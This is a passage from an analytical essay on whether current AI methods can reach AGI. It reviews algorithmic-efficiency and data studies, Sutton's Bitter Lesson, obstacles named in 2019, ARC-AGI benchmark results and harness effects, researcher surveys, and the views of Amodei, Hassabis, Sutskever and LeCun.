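The transformer's 72% also depends on a comparison with an LSTM from before 2017. Without the transformer, researchers would have kept looking for alternatives, and Freethink describes a state-space model that caught up with a transformer, which suggests they might have found one. The transformer's advantage over whatever they would have been using by 2023 is probably less than 352-fold, perhaps much less.

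*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, came to a similar conclusion by sorting well-known advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help at any scale, while compute-dependent ones need a large model to be useful. The most important advances were mostly compute-dependent. When Sanderson's team tested examples on a small model, the compute-independent advances helped, while the compute-dependent ones made no difference or did slight harm. The team could not explain why some advances depend on scale, though the compute-independent ones tended to work separately from attention.

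One of Sanderson's co-authors concluded in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the transformer is a partial exception. It was already several times more compute-efficient than the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, so a small laboratory could have noticed that it was better, but not that its advantage would keep growing with scale.

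### A steady trend without a steady supply of ideas

If a few ideas become more valuable as compute budgets grow, algorithmic progress can look steady even when nobody is discovering anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes nothing else. The developer's efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays fixed at twice the baseline when measured against an ordinary transformer. A smooth fall in compute requirements is therefore no evidence for the Median Group's assumption that researchers find insights at a constant pace.

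Even the factor of two may be too simple. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture of experts grew with compute. One found a 7-fold advantage at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but either would move mixture of experts from the minor refinements to the major ones.

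Many forecasts project compute and algorithms separately and multiply the results. If compute budgets grow fourfold each year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3, "effective compute" grows twelvefold. This approach implies that the algorithmic gain would continue at the same rate if budgets stopped growing. But if much of that gain comes from using the transformer at ever larger scales, it will shrink when budgets stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version in which better algorithms add nothing until there is enough compute to take advantage of them. If algorithmic progress depends on scale, a shortage of chips or electricity in the 2030s would slow it too.

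Scale also affects how easily researchers find ideas. Forethought argues that the transformer could not have stayed undiscovered for long, because at 2026 budgets even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM. Some of the ideas that AGI needs may also become easy to spot once laboratories have enough compute. Forecasters could use trends in budgets to estimate roughly when these will be found. Other ideas may look useless in every experiment anyone can afford today. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of an algorithm that makes small models worse but large ones better. Researchers would normally discard such an algorithm after the first test.

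### Better data

Data accounts for another large part of the savings. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han took a published model design and a published collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked. The 2025 collection draws on the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out the text that improves a model.

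Their combined saving is only 1.57 times a year, about half the rate that Ho and colleagues found in 2024. Patel and Han give several possible reasons, including that some ideas help only in larger models. Data may also matter less at the frontier than in their experiment. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one has room for almost any text, and strict filtering would leave it with too little training data. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which is training text written by other models, though laboratories now use it widely.

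Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that progress from 2022 to 2024 came largely from bigger models and more data, and that changes to the algorithms themselves have contributed more since then. His examples of such changes are reinforcement learning for language models and the Muon optimizer, though he considers reinforcement learning partly a success of data too, because it depends on a model that is already fairly good.

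The gains from better data are evidence that much of AI's progress will continue to come from engineering. Training a classifier to choose training text was an idea someone had to have, but laboratories can find improvements like this by testing many versions, and these improvements don't change how a model learns.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computing power becomes available, and a general method overtakes the one with built-in knowledge. Matuschak,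 in *Rich Sutton*, lists chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as the cases. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only methods that let a system discover things for itself.

If Sutton is right, forecasters should expect AGI to rely heavily on search and learning and to contain few clever theories of intelligence. But people also had to invent the methods that make use of compute, so compute is not all that matters. Sutton's rule gave researchers in 2016 no reason to replace the LSTM, which was already general in his sense. It had no built-in grammar, learned from data and improved with more compute.

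The figures of Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much time was saved by replacing the LSTM with the transformer. To match an early-style transformer the size of a 2023 model, an LSTM would have needed 352 times that model's compute. Training budgets were growing 4.1 times a year, so developers relying on LSTMs would have reached that point about four years later. This estimate could be too short, because it assumes that somebody would have paid for such an inefficient run and because LSTMs made poor use of the available chips. It could also be too long, because researchers would have kept improving the LSTM or found a substitute. Still, the estimate is a useful comparison for claims that a missing idea would delay AGI by decades. In this case, scale could in principle have made up for the missing idea, at enormous cost.

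Measuring new ideas by the compute they save also understates their contribution. Patel and Han think work on model design was valuable mainly because it made large amounts of compute usable. As models grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes very slow. Residual connections and DeepSeek's remedies for V4's unstable training solved problems like these. Small experiments show little or no benefit from such ideas, because small models train well enough without them.

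Sutton's argument is compatible with this. He was comparing kinds of ideas, and the transformer is the kind he recommends. His essay is good evidence that any ideas still missing will be general methods that improve with scale, but it doesn't show that none are missing. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, a repost of the essay, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts the lesson for problems that resemble search and learning, and asks where such problems end and what researchers should do beyond that point.

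### Abilities that no amount of compute would buy

A compute saving can be calculated only if both methods can reach the same result. Gundlach and colleagues note that if the older method levels off before reaching it, the saving is undefined, because the older method would in effect need infinite compute. The saving from an idea that was strictly necessary for AGI would be undefined in this way. Their ablations could not have detected such an idea, because they compared models at the lowest loss that every version reached.

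The task used to measure progress also matters. Suppose that AGI must keep learning from experience for months, and that current methods can't do this at any scale. Every eight months, developers could still halve the compute needed to predict text equally well without getting any closer to that ability, and neither the loss nor an ordinary benchmark would reveal the problem. These measurements would look the same if one more round of scaling were enough to produce the ability, so telling the two cases apart requires testing the ability itself.

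## Obstacles that were expected to need new ideas

Critics have argued for decades that neural networks cannot acquire certain abilities at any size, and claims from 2019 are now old enough to check. Gleave named four obstacles that August: memory, transfer between tasks, the step from simulators to real robots, and the number of examples a system needs. Two weeks earlier, AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) had listed twelve published arguments that the methods of the time would not lead to human-level AI. Six concern abilities, such as building causal models of the world or learning abstract rules. Three concern innate knowledge, the amount of training data and rare situations, and three are historical, for example that pioneers of earlier methods were also optimistic and turned out to be wrong.

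Some of these are not clear predictions. AI Impacts included works that plausibly supported pessimism even if their authors had not drawn that conclusion, and it took no position on which arguments were strong. AGI also might not need all of the abilities. Nobody can yet check the historical arguments, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks's suspicion that human-level AI will take hundreds of years. The table gives a rough verdict on the more specific items. Gleave uses "small variant" to mean the algorithms of 2019 with a few tricks added.

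| Obstacle named in 2019 | Position in late 2026 | What moved it | Novelty of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Good within a task, poor over months | Longer contexts, notes, automatic summaries | Small variant |
| Transfer between tasks | Mostly overcome in text and code | Pretraining on huge amounts of text | Known in 2019 |
| Simulation to reality | Works for flying, walking and some handling of objects | Reinforcement learning in randomised simulators | Known in 2019 |
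| Learning from few examples | Good within a prompt, poor in training | Scale, then reasoning models | Small variant |
| Nested structure of language, common sense | Mostly overcome in text | Transformers, human preferences | Known in 2019 |
| Recombining known parts, abstract rules | Mostly overcome on tests | Training on many small tasks, reasoning in words | Small variant |
| Causal models | Demonstrated in small, closed games | Unpublished training methods | Unknown |
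| Innate knowledge | Less of an obstacle than critics expected | Learning from data | Known in 2019 |
| Rare situations | Unsettled | Broader data | Known in 2019 |

The obstacles in language were overcome first. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning had no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as one clause inside another. Chatbots now handle it routinely. The transformer and learning from human preferences did much to make this possible, and both were two years old when AI Impacts made its list. In his interview with AI Impacts, Gleave also complained that "we can't do few-shot learning well", meaning that systems could not learn a task from a handful of examples. By 2020 GPT-3 could do this for many language tasks from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. It had much the same design as GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced six months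 before the interview, but more than 100 times as many parameters.

Another expected obstacle appeared in a 2017 experiment, in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn simple commands into sequences of actions. A network that had learned "jump" and "walk twice" almost always failed on "jump twice". In 2023 they reported that a standard transformer, with no change to its architecture, could match people on a similar test after training on a long series of small tasks that each required recombining known parts.

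Gleave had conceded that 10,000 times more compute might help a lot with his four obstacles. Training compute had been growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, and seven years at that rate multiplies it by about 19,000. So the field has roughly tested his idea, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of compute because training for reasoning was introduced during the same period.

### A test designed to resist scaling

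In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles, now part of a test called ARC-AGI-1, that he meant to be easy for people and hard for a system that relies on memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells by 30. An unknown rule, such as removing everything except the largest shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles doesn't help. Solvers need to know only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside.

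People take about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and offers prizes for beating them. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but combines several rules or steps in one puzzle. People need about 300 seconds for each of these puzzles.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
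|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview), 172 times the compute | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% |
| May 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% |

The ARC-AGI-1 figures are from a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. ARC Prize verified the Opus result. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles for ARC-AGI-1, but not on the test puzzles.

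These results also bear on innate knowledge, because Marcus had argued that intelligence relies on prior knowledge that learning can't feasibly supply. Chollet built his puzzles around the basic notions that psychologists consider the best candidates for such knowledge, and language models evidently learned enough of these notions from data. Even a small network can solve some of the puzzles without training on language. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a transformer that was trained from scratch on only ARC puzzles and reached 44% on the public evaluation set.

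### Scaling or a new idea

In June 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that existing methods had reached a plateau on his test, according to *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast*. He doubted that scaling up language models would solve it, but said the question was empirical. He also said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* explains this remark as a complaint about money going to language models instead of other approaches. Six months after the interview, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the test.

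Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and did not regard it as a defeat, since his argument had been against scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his evidence that GPT-4.5, a far larger model than its predecessors, reached only about 10% on ARC, while people score above 95%. He said the change in 2024 was "test-time adaptation", in which a system alters its own state to deal with an unfamiliar problem instead of staying fixed after training. In a later post, ARC Prize wrote that o3 had ended the period of scaling through pretraining alone.

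Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, who called o1 "just an LLM trained with RL" and said that o3 came from scaling up the reinforcement learning further. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought o3 could be a single language model writing out its answer, whereas Chollet had guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning while a second model judged them.

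DeepSeek's training method, published the following month, is evidence for the simpler account. It used no search and no second model to judge the reasoning steps, yet it produced a model comparable to o1 in mathematics. DeepSeek had also tried tree search but could not get it to scale. The result shows that reasoning of this general kind didn't require the methods Chollet had inferred, though it doesn't show how o3 worked.

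Chollet was right about pretraining. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, the latest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they could not reason before answering. His view that language models were the wrong approach has held up much less well, because the systems that passed his test were language models. The missing idea also built on existing methods, since chain-of-thought prompting was two years old when he described the plateau and reinforcement learning was decades old. A forecaster who accepted his diagnosis in June 2024 and allowed ten years for somebody to find the missing idea would have overestimated the wait by about nine and a half years, at least for this test.

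### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a person who is also seeing the game for the first time:

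level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. ARC Prize stops the attempt at that point to save money. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth one fifteenth of the total. A model that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the release, scored 0.50% after a rescoring in April.

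ARC Prize designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it, so a low score at launch follows from how the designers choose the tasks. It gives little indication of whether the models lacked something fundamental or needed a new method.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes recordings of play in which models noticed what a key did in one instance but did not infer a general rule. Others mistook the game for one from their training data, or finished a level without learning how the game worked. These failures look like the lack of causal models that Marcus, Lake and the computer scientist Judea Pearl described in the works on AI Impacts' list.

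Part of the trouble came from the harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes on its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

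OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but Chollet accepted its main point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his view that it is fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not software custom-made for the test. ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward any notes it writes, and the other uses the memory features provided by the model's developer.

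GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness in September 2026 and 99.9% on the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The previous record on the standard harness was 30.2%, set by Claude Opus 5 in July. Astra used its own shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned next. With OpenAI's memory features, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than people, a prediction that held for six months.

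The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness at full effort. For games of this length, the memory obstacle was largely solved by storing text and feeding it back in, which is engineering. But memory features can't account for the whole improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which had similar features when it scored 38.3% on public games that are easier than the private ones Astra played. OpenAI changed something else between the two models that mattered at least as much, and it hasn't published what.

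### High scores and general ability

A system can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that this happened, to some extent, with the first two versions of ARC-AGI. The puzzle files represent colours as numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt does not include the test's name or the colour each number stands for. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. It had probably been trained on a lot of ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent new puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the correct solutions. After millions of repetitions, these puzzles cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that few in the test are new to the model.

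Very small systems can do well too. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles after a few hours on one chip. Its designers built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids, and it can only do ARC puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules that explain the examples, and it solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24%, it reached 32% in the 2026 contest. So symbolic methods can still add something to neural ones, at least when computing power is tightly limited. The much higher scores of large language models suggest that symbolic methods aren't essential for this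 test.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest warning, because what it had learned about grid puzzles did not carry over well to grid games. In July 2026 it scored 92.5% on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Part of the gap arose because it lost its reasoning between moves, but it still scored far lower on the games when its memory was restored.

ARC-AGI-3 has better protection against this problem. The private games differ in kind from the public ones, and ARC Prize gives models no tools or hints in its official runs because it found that scores obtained with such help could be misleading. With a hand-written harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A laboratory could still train a model on thousands of similar games of its own, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did so. ARC Prize regards Astra as a step change but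 doesn't claim that it is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

The scores are still informative. AI programming tools became much more useful while reasoning models improved on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so the tests measured something with uses outside them. But scores and usefulness are only loosely related. In December 2026, Zvi judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, Astra's latest successor, had the intelligence but had gone backwards on many forms of usefulness. That is one experienced user's impression, but benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 don't measure what he was describing.

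Because OpenAI keeps its methods secret, outsiders also can't confirm that known ideas produced Astra's ability, even if that ability is fully general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Those terms describe current methods, but they could also describe a new and important reinforcement learning algorithm. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich raised this problem about o3 in 2024. In *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, he called its score a very impressive leap but said nobody could judge how impressive without knowing how the system worked.

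The entry for causal models in the table above therefore stays "unknown" for now. An open model with a published recipe could settle the question by matching Astra on ARC-AGI-3. If open models still trail by the three to six months that DeepSeek estimated, one should match Astra by about March 2027. A much longer delay would suggest an important secret method.

### Months of work, few examples and physical skill

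ARC-AGI-3 measures learning over a short time. Its designers wanted people to be able to finish each game in about 20 minutes, and a model's notes last only until the game ends. A person in a new job keeps learning for months, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 6,000 times as long as a 20-minute game. Continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience without losing old skills, is the part of Gleave's memory obstacle that remains.

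Developers have mostly tried to extend memory by keeping more text. DeepSeek-V4 can take in a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. If an office worker reads and hears 50,000 words a day, a model in the same job would fill that space in three weeks. Summarizing the text makes the space last longer but loses detail. Summaries may also be a poor way to store skills that are hard to put into words, such as sensing which customers are about to cancel.

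The alternative is to change the model's weights as it works. Entrants to the 2024 ARC competition did this on a small scale with test-time training, in which a system trains briefly on the examples it is given before it answers. One such system scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The method is ordinary gradient descent, so it needs no new theory. Repeating it for months is much harder, because networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new material, a problem researchers have known about since the 1980s. The weights of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 stay fixed after release unless somebody trains them again.

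Of the obstacles named in 2019, this one is the most likely to need a new idea. Still, evidence from 2026 gives some support to Gleave's later view that the problem isn't fundamental. In 20-minute games, better handling of text removed most of the difficulty with memory, which was more than developers had expected. Nobody knows whether the same approach will work over a year.

Within a task, the best models are now about as sample-efficient as people, and Astra learned most of the ARC-AGI-3 games from less experience than people do. In training, models are still far less efficient. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, while a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from BabyLM, a contest to train language models on little text. That is about 250,000 times as much text for the model as for the child. No plausible correction would close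 that gap, though the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model also learned dozens of languages and most of the sciences, and the child has the benefit of evolution and a body.

Vakde considers sample efficiency the most important problem in AI and trains small models on ARC puzzles to find out how much today's methods can learn from little data. His result and Cognizant's show that these methods can learn more than many people assumed. But both results depend on design choices that suit grids, so neither suggests a general method for learning from less data.

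Whether the gap matters depends on how much data the work provides. A laboratory pays for a large training run once and can then use the model everywhere, so inefficient training is tolerable where text is plentiful. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate any field in which the underlying model already knows enough and a program can check the answers exactly. In other fields, collecting the knowledge and building the checks is expensive. Part of the problem is therefore a question of investment, but that part excludes work in which good data is scarce and nobody can quickly tell whether an answer was right, such as running a company or choosing a research direction.

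The ARC tests don't measure physical skill, and their games wait for each move so that reflexes don't matter. But transferring skills from simulation to reality has also become easier with existing methods. Two months after Gleave said that the transfer "just barely works sometimes", OpenAI showed a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. A conventional program chose the turns, and a network trained only in simulation moved the fingers. OpenAI had varied the simulator's friction, weights and sizes so widely during training that real conditions amounted to one more variation. The hand succeeded in 60% of attempts on moderately scrambled cubes and 20% on the hardest. In 2023, a drone that Elia Kaufmann and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, with corrections from real flights, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

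Handling unfamiliar objects has been harder than flying. Brooks had cited manipulating objects with a robot arm as a task that researchers had specified decades earlier and still not solved. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. A model for images and text, trained further on robot movements, controlled the robots, so the approach again extended current methods. The robots were slow and often made mistakes. Robot data also remains scarce, which makes inefficient training a bigger problem here than in language.

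Machines' lack of physical skill may not delay AGI if the definition covers only cognitive work. It would delay AGI under the definition AI Impacts used for its 2019 list, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including physical tasks such as changing a patient's dressing.

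## What researchers say is still missing

Researchers who doubt that today's AI will grow into AGI mostly name the same weaknesses. According to The Decoder, a panel of 24 experienced researchers found in 2025 that AI plans badly over long periods, can't learn continuously, lacks a structured memory of past events, reasons poorly about causes and has little contact with the physical world. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, gave a similar list in January 2026. Researchers agree much less about what it would take to fix these weaknesses. Some expect more work on current methods to be enough, while others think it will take a discovery or two, or a different kind of AI.

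### What 76% of respondents rejected

The panel, part of a scientific society called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, also surveyed 475 people, two thirds of them academics (AAAI, 2025). About 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

Scaling adds no new methods, so anyone who thinks AGI needs one should answer "unlikely". The 76% therefore includes people who expect AGI to be a transformer with a new kind of memory, which would keep nearly everything in today's systems, as well as people who think neural networks are a dead end.

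Other answers suggest that most respondents wanted to add something to current methods. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 77% thought it very important to combine machine learning with other forms of reasoning. IBM's *Beyond big models* interviews Francesca Rossi, the society's president during the study. It says the majority believed that deep learning alone isn't enough and needs structured reasoning and a better grasp of cause and effect. The panel's chapter on robots is even more optimistic, suggesting that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for a robot with human-level abilities.

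Many respondents expected the addition to be large. About 62% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning needs. Only about 55% of the sample answered these questions, so that is roughly a third of everyone surveyed. "Half" is also hard to define. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad partly by writing proofs in a formal language that a computer could check. A year later it reached gold with a model that reasoned in ordinary English. If developers train such a model on answers that a symbolic program has checked, respondents might disagree about whether the result is half symbolic or a pure neural network.

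The survey's date also matters, because the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as the first reasoning models appeared. Respondents who took "current approaches" to mean language models trained mainly to predict text could already be right, because developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning. In that case, their answer would not show whether AGI needs another new idea beyond reinforcement learning.

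### A breakthrough within five years

The news site Cybernews asked about methods more directly in a small survey from October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, it questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to AI papers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the percentages.

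| What AGI needs | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| A fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% | 54 |
| Current methods might be enough | 26.2% | 27 |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% | 20 |

Cybernews asked different people and offered them a middle answer, so the results don't show that doubts about current methods fell from 76% to 52% in a year and a half.

Of the same researchers, 23 said that AGI already existed, 25 expected it within two years and 20 within three to five years. The other 35 gave a later date, said it was impossible or gave no estimate. Even if all 35 were among the 54 who thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, the remaining 19 of the 54 thought AGI already existed or was no more than five years away. So at least a third of those who saw a need for a breakthrough did not think AGI was distant.

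More people said that AGI exists (23) than said that current methods are enough to build it (20), which is hard to reconcile because any existing AGI must have been built with current methods. A few respondents may have answered carelessly, or treated "might be enough" as a modest way of saying yes. Even if Cybernews had drawn a random sample, the 52% would have a margin of error of about 10 points with only 103 respondents.

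### Surveys about dates

Larger surveys have focused on when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). In April and May 2026, the panel considered which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This is close to a question about methods, but the institute's published highlights don't break down the answers.

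The experts gave dates for a demanding definition of AGI. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039.

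*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026, is also mostly about when AI will reach human-level abilities, how fast it will progress and how good or bad the results may be. Researchers answered the questions in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). They gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.

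Such dates reveal little about whether researchers think AGI needs new methods. A researcher who says 2050 may think that AGI requires a great discovery, or that all the ideas exist but it will take 25 years to build the power stations, collect the data and make the systems reliable.

### The case for current methods

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made the most explicit case that current methods will suffice. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he returned to his "big blob of compute" hypothesis, which he had set out in a 2017 memo, before OpenAI released its first GPT model. He had argued that clever techniques matter little compared with a few ingredients, including compute, plenty of good and varied data, long training, an objective that keeps producing improvement at larger scales, and enough numerical stability for training to work. Text prediction then improved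 with scale much as he had expected, and he told Patel that reinforcement learning was now showing the same pattern.

Amodei gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center", and his hunch was that it would take one to three years. He was not sure that continual learning would be necessary, because a model trained on enough different tasks, with enough text in its context window, might do a job well without further changes to its weights.

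80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* adds an argument that doesn't depend on any particular ingredient. Several things drive progress, including more compute for training, more compute for running models and more researchers, and all of them seemed likely to continue until at least 2028. New drivers have also appeared every couple of years, so if one stops working, developers may already have another.

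Amodei's hypothesis has held up well, but his list doesn't name some of the ideas that made it work. Researchers had to find the objectives that scale, which include policy gradients, learning from human preferences and GRPO. Numerical stability covers residual connections and the Adam optimizer. Two people could agree about everything that happened between 2017 and 2026 and still disagree about whether to call these ideas breakthroughs or ingredients. The argument from new drivers has the same weakness, because a driver that doesn't exist yet may turn out to be a new idea.

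### One or two more breakthroughs

Hassabis said in January 2026 that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs before we'll get to AGI" (Fortune, 2026). The missing capabilities he listed were learning from a few examples, continual learning, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. His definition of AGI covers every cognitive ability people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. He thinks AI would have to come up with important conjectures of its own, not only prove existing ones. At about the same time, he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at roughly 50%.

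He did not expect these breakthroughs to replace current systems. In December 2025 he had said that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, because the result will be at least a key component of AGI and could be the whole of it. So he and Amodei disagree about how likely scaling is to be enough, and partly about how demanding the definition of AGI should be.

Ilya Sutskever's view is closer to Amodei's than it sounds. Sutskever helped build AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist before he founded Safe Superintelligence, which works only on superintelligent AI. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

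Sutskever's main evidence was the gap between models' test scores and their usefulness. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but companies train their models like the first, with huge numbers of exercises that resemble the tests. He concluded that models generalise far worse than people do, and that nobody has found the principle that would fix this.

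A few days after the interview, Sutskever wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements while "something important will continue to be missing". He was correcting the many people who had taken the interview as a prediction that progress would stall. He expected AI that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. He had ideas about how to build it but would not describe them, so outsiders can't tell how new they are.

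Models have improved a good deal since he spoke. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games from less experience than people need. That is the kind of learning he said was missing, though games are a narrow setting. His bug example may also be out of date. His broader complaint is harder to dismiss, because a model can still score well without being as useful as its scores suggest, as Zvi found with Astra's successor.

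### A different approach, for three reasons

LeCun objects to what language models learn from. In October 2024 he called transformer-based systems incompatible with human-level intelligence, according to Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*. He has since left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds alternatives. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still considered language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

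He often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

The text used to train a large language model, about 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes. A person would need several hundred thousand years to read it. LeCun concludes that text can't supply what a small child learns by looking at the world. But children who are born blind grow up as intelligent as anyone else, so people evidently don't need most of the visual data to become intelligent.

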